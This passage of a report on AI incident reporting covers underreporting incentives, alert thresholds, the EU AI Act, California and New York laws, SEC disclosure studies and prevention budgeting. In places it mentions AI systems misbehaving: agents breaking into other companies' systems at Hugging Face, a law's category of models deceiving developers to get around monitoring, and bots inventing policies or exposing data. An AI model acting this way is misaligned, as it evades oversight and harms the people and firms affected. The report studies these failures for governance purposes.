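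Few organisations seem to have tested how they would respond to an AI incident. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reports that 71% of organisations in another ISACA survey had not run any exercises for this. Only 3% had mature, formal instructions for handling AI incidents, and 30% had not started on the problem. ISACA, like BSI, has a commercial interest in the subject. Alongside the findings, its strategy chief recommended an AI maturity model from an institute that ISACA owns.

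The bank could run an exercise without a real incident by giving the 200 loan cases, one at a time, to a member of staff and seeing who hears about them. Within an afternoon, it would find that nobody above the support team does.

### Why people keep bad news from the board

Some incidents never reach the board because a manager decides not to report them. In a survey that the security company VikingCloud announced in 2025 (*Nearly 80% of Cybersecurity Leaders Fear They Could Be the Target*), 48% of security leaders said they had not reported a material cyber incident to their executives or board in the past year. Of the companies where this happened, 86% had failed to report more than one incident.

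The survey covered 200 security professionals, all directors or above, in the United States, Britain and Ireland. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The respondents also had to judge which incidents were material, and VikingCloud sells protection that alarming figures encourage people to buy. The survey was not about AI incidents. But the respondents reported something unflattering about their own conduct, which is harder to dismiss as boasting.

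Asked for their reasons, 44% cited fear of financial or reputational harm if the incident became public or had regulatory consequences, and 40% feared that leaders would punish them instead of helping. VikingCloud's Jon Marler told Cybersecurity Dive that leaders need to find out whether this is happening in their own companies, but without "a witch hunt". Punishing people for not reporting past incidents would confirm the fear of punishment that the 40% described.

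A bonus for keeping incidents low gives managers another reason to underreport them. Suppose the bank promises its head of support a bonus if fewer than five incidents in a quarter are rated high or critical. She could earn it by making the bot safer, which might take months and a larger budget, or by finding fewer incidents or rating them lower. If the loss from an incident is somewhere between €9,000 and €13,000, she can rate it medium by estimating €9,500. That isn't an outright lie, but the executive in charge of risk won't hear about the incident.

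Such choices can show up in the records. Real losses are unlikely to cluster just below a reporting threshold, so if the bank had recorded 30 incidents with losses between €9,000 and €10,000 but only four between €10,000 and €11,000, someone should check how staff estimated the losses.

Workplace safety has long had the same problem. A factory may give a whole crew a prize for a month without a reported injury. If a worker cuts his hand on the 29th and reports it, the whole crew loses the prize. A cut is easier to hide than a broken leg, so minor injuries are the most likely to go unreported, even when they could have revealed a dangerous machine. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, allows prizes for low injury rates unless employers run them in a way that discourages reporting.

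It is unknown how much AI incident targets discourage reporting, and the case against them rests mostly on incentives. The finding that better-led nursing units recorded more errors is consistent with that case, since a hospital that rewarded low counts would have favoured the worse-led units. Yet a company that measures nothing gives its head of support little reason to fix a faulty support bot. The problem is tying her pay to a number she can lower without making anyone safer.

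### How much leaders should hear

Thresholds are useful because they limit how many incidents reach leadership. Directors meet a few times a year, so a board that reviewed all 240 incidents would have little time for anything else. Directors also can't judge whether one customer's fee dispute matters. If every case triggered an alert, executives would soon ignore the alerts, including the one about the data leak. The Commission says it designed DORA's thresholds partly to avoid burdening smaller firms.

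Gomez and colleagues discuss an extreme version of the problem. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, which the paper puts at around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An alert triggered by the existence of such harm would always be on, but if the harm didn't trigger an alert, executives might never discuss it.

The paper proposes alerting leaders when the rate of harm changes abnormally. Banks already do this with fraud. They expect some losses and raise an alert when those losses exceed an agreed limit. The Bank of England similarly expects financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption would be intolerable.

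Suppose a support bot averages 20 seriously wrong answers a week, and its company alerts an executive only when the weekly number exceeds 30, rather than after every such answer. If errors occur independently and usage is steady, chance alone would set off the alert in roughly one week in 75, or about once every year and a half. If a software update raised the average to 45, the alert would almost certainly go off within a week.

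An alert based on change can miss steady losses. The bank's loan cases ran at 60, 70 and 70 a month, so if the bank had treated January as normal, the alert would not have gone off even as the losses passed €100,000. A rule that adds up losses by cause would have detected them. The bank needs both rules, because a sudden jump in errors may be dangerous long before it causes large losses.

Slow growth can also escape notice if the company keeps updating its baseline for what is normal. If a bot's errors rise by 10% a quarter, they will double in less than two years, though no quarter will look much worse than the one before. Gomez and colleagues warn that a reliable baseline takes a lot of data, and that without agreed definitions each developer will set its own. A company's definition of normal therefore determines how much harm it can do before its leaders hear about it.

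## What the law requires companies to report and what investors see

People outside a company mostly learn about its AI failures from journalists, or from reports that the law makes the company file. Each law has its own definition of a reportable incident, usually a narrower one than companies use internally. These are the main rules that could apply to an AI failure, apart from DORA, the EU law for financial firms:

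| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" |
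| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | The state | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| US securities law, risk factors | Companies registered with the SEC | Material risks | The public | Every year, with quarterly updates |
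| US securities law, cyber rule | Companies registered with the SEC | Material cyber incidents | The public | Four business days |

The deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident or, under the cyber rule, when it decides that the incident is material. A provider that takes 80 days to notice a serious incident and reports it on day 95 has met the EU's 15-day limit, so a company with poor monitoring can still file every report on time.

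### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

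The list resembles the OECD's, but most of the harms have to be serious, and near misses don't count. Paraphrases sometimes lose the exclusion of near misses. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidance, describes a serious incident as one in which a system "causes or may cause" such harm. Adding "or may cause" would make a big difference. The invented company with 1,000 failures a month had 37 confirmed harms but 270 confirmed or plausible ones, although few of either would be serious enough for the Act.

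Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and some safety functions in regulated products, but not ordinary customer-service bots. According to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, the provider has to report a serious incident to the national authority that supervises the market, and a company that only uses the system has to tell the provider and the authorities when it identifies one. Banks and other financial firms have a lighter duty because DORA already covers their technology incidents. According to A&O Shearman, they have to file an additional AI Act report only when an incident involves fundamental rights, as with discriminatory loan approvals.

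The start date of the reporting duty is hard to pin down. When the European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the duty was due to begin in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

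The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 73, but it did postpone other rules, including those that make a system high-risk. Providers therefore probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until the later dates. However, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the reporting duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products.

Some high-risk systems may never come under the reporting duty. Under the amended Act, a system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For example, a company that starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could never owe a report under Article 73, even if the tool unlawfully ranks older applicants lower for the next five years.

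The Omnibus also changes who receives some reports. If one company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the provider usually reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The same goes for high-risk AI built into a very large online platform. The AI Office then passes the information to a national authority. None of these reports has to be public.

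### Reports about the most powerful models

A separate duty covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for the reports. Digital Policy Alert links the template to a voluntary code of practice for these developers. The code sets its own deadlines, from two days for disrupted critical infrastructure to 15 for most other serious harms. It also allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that Article 3(49) does not mention.

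The scope of this duty is unsettled. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, raises the possibility that the company reported more than the Act required. The definition allows both views. Agents broke into other companies' systems, but it is debatable whether a break-in that destroys nothing is "serious harm to property".

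A developer unsure whether to report an incident has some reason to do so because, according to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission also makes its own inquiries, and by late November it was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described incidents at AI labs as the first test of how the rules are enforced.

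### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this results in death or bodily injury
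- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first three require an injury or an enormous loss. The fourth doesn't, so it can cover a near miss, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control under this law, although most people would probably call it one.

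New York's RAISE Act follows California's definitions closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Both laws are about disasters, so the ordinary failures that make up most of a company's incident log fall far below their thresholds. California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the reports without naming the companies.

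At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards could matter more for everyday failures than either state law if they require companies to log failures consistently and let auditors check the logs, but they would not by themselves make any of that information public.

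*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Materiality in US securities law

US securities law has no general rule about AI incidents. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to disclose material information, meaning information with a substantial likelihood of being considered important by a reasonable investor. For an event that may not happen, courts weigh its probability against the size of its effect. A 10% chance of a $1 billion penalty could be material long before any court imposes the penalty.

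Materiality depends on the company as well as the event. An AI failure that costs $50 million equals half the annual revenue of a company that takes in $100 million, but 0.05% of the revenue of one that takes in $100 billion. The smaller company would have to tell its investors, while the larger one probably wouldn't, even though the victims lost just as much.

Cyber incidents are the one exception to the general approach. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 rule that requires companies to report material cyber incidents within four days on Form 8-K, which companies use for news that can't wait for the next quarterly report. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, and the company may not unreasonably delay that decision. Accidentally exposing data can also count as a cyber incident.

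*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that the SEC has declined to write a similar rule for AI. The paper also explains why a company may prefer silence to a vague warning. Private investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. But a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened may be misleading investors. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of user data this way. Courts disagree about when such statements are misleading.

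### The three failures under each rule

The failures at Cursor, DPD and Meta happened at different times, and some of these laws did not apply to some of the companies. To compare the rules fairly, suppose all three failures happened again in late 2028, to companies that operate in the EU, are registered with the SEC, and developed the powerful models behind their own bots or agents.

| Rule | Cursor's invented login policy | DPD's swearing bot | Meta's data exposure |
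|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, a support bot is not high-risk | No, for the same reason | Probably not, because an internal assistant is not normally high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No, the harm is not serious | No, the harm is not serious | Possibly, if the exposure broke data protection law |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No, nobody was injured |
| SEC risk factors | At most a general warning about AI errors | At most a general warning about harmful content | At most a general warning about AI agents |
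| SEC cyber rule | No, it is not a cyber incident | No, it is not a cyber incident | Only if the company judges it material |

None of the three incidents would clearly require a report under a law written for AI. Meta's comes closest, but only because it exposed data. If it affected people in the EU, Meta might have to notify a privacy regulator within 72 hours under the General Data Protection Regulation, which predates today's chatbots.

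Even if a support bot made up 700 features a month, as at the hypothetical company, each case would still fall below the EU's reporting threshold. A company would have to disclose the cases to investors only if together they threatened enough revenue or created enough legal risk to be material.

Meta's annual report gave investors a general warning in January 2026, two months before the agent's post exposed the data. It mentioned "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Investors could learn from this that an agent might cause problems, but not how often Meta's agents did.

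### How often a specific incident appears in company filings

Warnings like Meta's have become common. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues analysed more than 30,000 filings in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the mentions were generic. Among the large companies in the S&P 500, every industry had AI-related disclosures by 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026).

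Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tried to identify the companies behind the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026. They dropped 398 incidents because the records named no identifiable firm, 243 because the company was private, and others because they couldn't match the organisation confidently or it didn't meet their criteria. This left 307 incidents at 21 companies, with 238 of the incidents at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft.

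For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found. In four cases (1.3%), a filing identified the incident itself. In three more, a filing reported a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence without clearly describing the incident. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same technology or the same kind of harm, and for 22 they contained nothing related.

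The general language covered both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. In the other 194, it covered one of the two. For example, a company whose chatbot had defamed someone might have warned investors about chatbots, or about misinformation, but not about chatbots producing misinformation.

Seven disclosures is an upper limit. A second reviewer disagreed with how all three legal cases were classified. The researchers rechecked them and moved one, over General Motors' Smart Driver service, into the group that identified the incident. The other two could arguably count as general warnings, which would reduce the total to five.

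Two of the seven had a dollar figure attached. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment for Cruise, its self-driving car unit. The other five involved matters such as litigation and investigations, with no figure attached to the incident. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI, or the 70 involving misinformation or other harmful content, led to a disclosure of either kind. These two categories are the study's closest equivalents to Cursor's invented policy and DPD's rude poems.

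Companies were not clearly more likely to disclose severe incidents than limited ones. They disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones. With so few disclosures, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The test could reliably detect a difference only if the disclosure rate for severe incidents was about 13% or higher.

The main result is better supported. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents, without using search terms, and found no disclosures they had missed. With a sample of 40, the miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. The undisclosed share stayed between 92.5% and 99% when they changed the time window or left out the companies with the most incidents. But they didn't check earnings calls, press releases or company websites, so investors may have heard about some of these incidents in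 other ways, especially since all of them had attracted enough attention to get into a public database.

### Which kinds of harm companies warn about

Allmendinger and colleagues asked the easier question of whether a company's filings had warned about the right kind of risk. They combined incidents from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC, and matched them to the filings of 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. The researchers used language models to sort incidents and risk warnings into the same 24 risk types, and a person checked samples of the results.

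For 950 incidents (50%), the company had not disclosed the risk type when the incident began and did not disclose it in its next regular filing. For 845 (44.5%), it disclosed the risk type both before and after. For 99, it disclosed the risk type only afterwards, and for seven, it dropped an earlier disclosure.

Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as damage to the supply of reliable news or to democratic processes. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the company's filings already included a warning that covered this kind of output. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a harm that no warning in Alphabet's filings matched.

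Large companies might warn about so many risks that some match their incidents by luck. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance about 29% of social system harms, but they actually warned about 1%. The sample had only 169 of these harms, though, and they account for about 17% of the undisclosed incidents, so they are not the main reason the overall figure is 50%. System failures account for 28% because they were much more common.

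The classification scheme also affected the result. The researchers repeated the comparison with broader categories, so that a warning about one harm could count for a wider range of incidents:

| Categories used for matching | All incidents undisclosed | System failures undisclosed | Social system harms undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 7 broad domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
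| Any AI harm at all | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Every row uses the same incidents and filings. With seven domains, a warning that a chatbot might give wrong answers also counts as a warning about harm to the news media, so the figure for social system harms falls from 98% to 58%. Allmendinger and colleagues prefer the 24 types for this reason, and they are probably right, since an investor who read about chatbot errors would not think of Turkish newspapers. But a company that wanted to look transparent could defend the 26% figure.

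Even with the 24 types, companies get credit for vague warnings. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about the false answers that its Bing chatbot gave in long conversations. In a sample of 94 incidents with a matching disclosure, almost half matched only a general sentence like this. If a rule required companies to describe the harm more specifically, the undisclosed share would be well above 50%.

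This is also why the two studies are consistent. Chincholikar and Chawla looked for the event and found 97.7% of incidents undisclosed, whereas Allmendinger and colleagues looked for the type of risk and found 50% undisclosed. In the larger study, too, companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

Disclosure has improved quickly by the looser measure. The share of incidents with no matching risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies don't seem to have added these disclosures in response to their own incidents. Of the 972 occasions on which a company disclosed a risk type for the first time, only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at that company. More than a quarter of the 972 came in the first three months of 2024, the first season of annual reports after ChatGPT had been out for a full year. An investor who compared filings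 from 2022 and 2024 would have seen many more warnings about AI, but could not have inferred that the companies adding them had experienced more incidents.

Neither study shows that a company broke the law. An incident may be missing from a filing because it wasn't material, and neither group of researchers tried to judge that. Both studies started from public databases that rely heavily on press reports, so they could not count failures that never became public. The larger study leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

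### Whether companies should disclose harm to others

The low figure for social system harms matters only if such harms belong in company filings, and people disagree about that. Under financial materiality, companies should disclose only what matters to investors. Harm to other people will usually matter to investors eventually, because it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Under impact materiality, companies should also disclose serious harm to people outside the company, even if it never costs the company anything. The EU requires both, an approach called double materiality, for sustainability reports. Those reports cover ten topics, none of which is specifically about AI.

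The two sides disagree partly about a fact: how often harm to outsiders ends up costing the company money. The larger study suggests that this depends on whether a victim can make a claim. A person who suffers discrimination or loses private data can complain, sue or leave, and companies disclosed nearly half of the risk types in such cases. When news becomes less reliable, no particular person can sue. Fraud falls in between, with companies leaving out 42% of incidents. Many of these involved scammers using AI on a platform, where the victims bear most of the loss and US law largely shields the platform from liability for what others post.

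Allmendinger and colleagues take this as support for double materiality. They acknowledge that they observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost. If an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing, its absence would show a gap in the standard. If the company kept quiet about a cost, the absence would instead show a failure to follow the standard.

The EU's AI incident reports go to authorities and California's are confidential, so the public cannot see them. This weakens the argument for the narrower standard, which is that the SEC exists to protect investors and other regulators should deal with harm to the public. A better argument against simply requiring more risk warnings comes from cybersecurity. After the SEC issued guidance on cyber risks in 2011, companies began to disclose them whether or not they were especially exposed, and the link between their warnings and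 later breaches weakened. A similar requirement for AI could produce thousands of warnings like Microsoft's.

Strauss and colleagues propose adding AI risks to existing filings, using the cyber rule as a model. A four-day rule for AI incidents would at least produce reports of actual events instead of warnings about possible ones. But if it kept the materiality test, it would probably add few of the 127 generative-AI errors and content incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla found missing, because a single wrong answer is trivial to a company the size of Alphabet.

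Allmendinger and colleagues also suggest making harm more expensive for companies without changing the standard. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for AI practices that it prohibits. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €7 billion, which any investor would want to know about. Fines of this size could bring some harms into filings without a new disclosure rule. They would work best where an authority can prove who caused the harm and who suffered it, but such proof is hardest to get for the harms that companies disclose least. To fine Alphabet over the Turkish news sites, for instance, a regulator would have to find a legal duty that the company had breached and show that its search changes had driven the readers away.

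## How incident figures affect spending and spending affects later figures

Fines and lawsuits give a company a reason to prevent AI failures, but its managers still have to decide how much prevention is worth. One way is to start from the expected loss, the amount that failures would cost in an average year. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, gives the standard formula:

expected loss = expected number of incidents × average cost of an incident

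If a support bot causes 1,000 failures a year and each costs the company $2,000 in refunds and staff time, the expected loss is $2 million. A manager who asks for $300,000 to prevent a quarter of the failures can argue that the company would save $500,000. But if staff have recorded only 100 failures, the expected loss appears to be $200,000, and she seems to be asking for more than all the failures cost.

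One year's count is a poor guide to rare, expensive failures. Another company might have one $10 million failure every five years on average, which also gives an expected loss of $2 million a year. In about 82% of years it would have no such failure (e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82). If it based each budget on the previous year's losses, it would usually spend nothing on preventing the next failure.

The recorded loss may not fall in proportion to the number of missing incidents. Suppose 100 of the support bot's failures cost $11,000 each and the other 900 cost $1,000 each, which still adds up to $2 million. If staff record 60 of the expensive failures and 40 of the cheap ones, they capture 10% of the failures but 35% of the loss ($700,000). Expensive AI failures may well leave more traces, such as refunds and legal bills, but staff at the US hospitals that inspectors studied were hardly more likely to report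 the most serious harms than lesser ones.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect its information from attack. In their model, spending makes an attack less likely to succeed, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The company chooses the amount z that gives the largest net benefit:

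net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × L − z

Here v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more, and S(z, v) is that probability after it spends z. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks, so v × L is the expected loss before any new spending. The company should stop spending when one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

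Gordon and Loeb worked this out for two broad families of curves that describe how S falls as spending rises. In both, the best budget was never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and usually much lower.

Suppose a company has an expected loss of $10 million. On one of their curves, spending z million dollars divides that loss by 1 + 0.4z.

| Spending on prevention | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
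|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| $1.0m | $7.1m | $8.1m |
| $2.5m | $5.0m | $7.5m |
| $3.7m | $4.0m | $7.7m |
| $5.0m | $3.3m | $8.3m |

The company does best by spending $2.5 million, a quarter of its expected loss. Spending $3.7 million, the maximum under the 37% rule, would be slightly worse.

If the company has recorded only a tenth of its losses, the ceiling appears to be about $0.37 million instead of $3.7 million. The best budget can shrink even further. With an apparent expected loss of $1 million, the first dollar of prevention seems to save only 40 cents, so the best budget appears to be zero. If the company had recorded half of its losses, the best budget would appear to be about $1 million. On this curve, any company that records less than a quarter of a $10 million loss would conclude that prevention isn't worth paying for.

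Some risks justify spending more than 37% of the expected loss. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* considers controls that can eliminate or nearly eliminate a risk if a company spends enough. Under Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions, the best budget can then approach 50% of the expected loss. It can approach 100% if the model drops one technical condition about the shape of the curve. For example, suppose spending $9 million would eliminate a $10 million expected loss, and each dollar would reduce the loss by the same amount. Each dollar would save about $1.11, so the company should spend all $9 million. Revoking an AI agent's permission to delete files is somewhat similar because it eliminates one kind of failure.

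*Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% figure to a wide range of other curves. Maryland Smith Research (2026) still recommends it as a benchmark for cybersecurity budgets. Gordon and Loeb suggested that their model could also give insights into protecting other assets. But many AI failures involve no attacker, and their costs may not follow any of these curves.

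The model also leaves out some of the most important AI risks. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses, because companies would sensibly pay more than the average loss to avoid those, and they counted only losses to the company itself. If a bot gives a customer dangerous medical advice and she neither complains nor sues, her injury costs the company nothing, so under the model the company should spend nothing to prevent it.

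### Two firms with the same number of failures

Two invented firms, Ashby and Barlow, show how a difference in recording can affect safety. Each has 1,000 AI failures in its first year, each costing $2,000. Ashby records 10% of them and Barlow 50%. Each firm spends an amount equal to half its recorded losses on prevention, and every $100,000 spent prevents 5% of the next year's failures. Their use of AI grows by 20% a year, so without prevention each would have 1,200 failures in the second year.

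| | Ashby | Barlow |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in year 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded | 100 | 500 |
| Recorded loss | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Spending on prevention | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Share of year 2 failures prevented | 5% | 25% |
| Failures in year 2 | 1,140 | 900 |
| Recorded | 114 | 450 |

In year 2, Ashby has 27% more failures than Barlow, but an investor who saw only the recorded incidents would think Barlow was about four times worse.

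Ashby's records also make prevention look like a waste of money. The firm spent $100,000 to prevent 60 failures that would have cost $120,000. But staff would have recorded only six of them, so even a finance director who knew exactly what share of failures the firm had prevented would calculate a saving of only $12,000. Barlow has the same problem to a lesser degree. It spent $500,000 and saved $600,000, but its records would show only $300,000 of that saving. In this example, a firm would have to record more than 83% of its failures for its own figures to show prevention paying for itself within a year.

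If both firms keep following the same rules, and the failures they have prevented don't come back, the difference in their safety grows while their recorded counts gradually converge.

| | Ashby's failures | Ashby's records | Barlow's failures | Barlow's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Year 2 | 1,140 | 114 | 900 | 450 |
| Year 3 | 1,290 | 129 | 837 | 419 |
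| Year 10 | 2,407 | 241 | 695 | 347 |
| Eventually | 3,333 | 333 | 667 | 333 |

The counts end up equal because both firms' budgets depend on recorded losses. Preventing one in six failures, which costs about $333,000, offsets the 20% growth in use and stops failures from increasing. Each firm spends that much only when it records $667,000 of losses, or 333 incidents. Ashby has 3,333 failures when it records 333 incidents and Barlow has 667, but a regulator comparing their reports would see no difference between them.

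Suppose that Barlow improves its monitoring and records 60% of its failures in year 2. Its count rises from 500 to 540, although its failures have fallen from 1,000 to 900. If the board follows the usual rule, it spends $540,000 instead of $450,000, and failures fall to 788 in year 3 instead of 837. If the board decides that prevention has failed and cuts the budget, better monitoring will have led to more failures.

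Cooke cites a real case of such a rise. After Buffalo General Hospital introduced an incident reporting system, staff reported 20% more incidents, but actual losses did not change. The increase would be much larger at Ashby, which would report 570 incidents, up from 100, if it matched Barlow's original 50% in year 2. Whoever had improved the monitoring would have to explain the increase.

Real budgets don't follow such a simple rule. A single failure that reaches the newspapers can free up more money than hundreds of recorded ones. The first $100,000 spent on prevention probably achieves more than the fifth $100,000. If so, Barlow's advantage would be smaller than in the example, though Ashby would miss the most useful spending.

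### When success leads to cuts

A low count can also lead to underspending at a company that has made real progress. By year 3, Barlow's count has fallen from 500 to 419, and under its rule it would spend about $419,000. Suppose the finance director decides that a shrinking problem doesn't need that much and cuts the budget to $100,000. In year 4, the firm has 954 failures instead of 794. The extra 160 cost about $320,000, roughly what the cut saved. But Barlow records only half of the extra failures, so it appears to be about $160,000 better off.

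Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain why organisations make such cuts and have trouble reversing them. Over a decade, they carried out more than a dozen case studies at companies in industries from semiconductors to oil. They found that managers under pressure to raise output often took time away from maintenance and improvement. Output rose immediately, but equipment and working methods took months or years to deteriorate. When problems increased, staff had to spend more time dealing with them and had even less time for prevention. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

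A 1991 study found that the chemicals company Du Pont spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders. Yet its plants were available 10–15% less of the time, because mechanics were mostly repairing breakdowns instead of preventing them. Du Pont then taught staff at some plants to plan maintenance and eliminate defects. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not.

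One member of the Du Pont team worried that "as soon as you get the problems down, people will be taken away". Company-wide cost-cutting then reduced staff and limited the programme's expansion. Repenning and Sterman don't claim that falling breakdowns caused those cuts, so this is only partial evidence that success leads to cuts.

Improvement can also look like failure at first. When a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted a similar programme in 1994, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. The managers kept going because they had already played a simulation game in which costs rose before they fell. A company that begins to monitor its AI systems properly could likewise spend more and record more incidents for several months. If the board expected both to fall quickly, it might cancel the work just before the results improved.

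The same pressure can make the records worse. Repenning and Sterman found that engineers at all the organisations they studied routinely hid serious design problems because they feared how managers would react. Engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". An AI team with a tight launch date may have similar reasons to fix a fault without reporting it or leave it for later, so the incident count could be lowest when the team is taking the most risks.

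Cooke built a computer simulation of this problem, based on the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia, where an explosion killed 26 miners in 1992. In the simulation, managers gave production priority over safety. Losses fell at first, which Cooke says would "fool" managers into thinking things were improving, but incidents became more and more frequent until a disaster was inevitable. He then added a system in which workers reported incidents, investigators looked for the causes, and managers fixed them. Losses fell sharply and stayed low, and even a weak version of the system did better than none.

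Cooke and Rohleder (2006), in *Learning from incidents*, developed the idea further and presented such a system as a way to combat complacency. The simulations show how the pattern could arise, but their results depend on the researchers' assumptions. Cooke's version assumes that corrective action makes incidents less severe. It also assumes that the company always has enough money and staff to investigate them, so it can't show what happens when a falling count leads to a smaller budget. Cooke also acknowledged that little or no empirical evidence existed on whether incident learning systems make a difference.

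Cooke's simulation suggests that lower expected loss is a better target than a low incident count. Expected loss depends on both the number of incidents and their average cost, so a company can reduce its losses by making each incident less harmful, even if it records more of them. Cooke predicts that with an effective system, the number of reported incidents may rise at first while their average severity falls.

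### Near misses that look like successes

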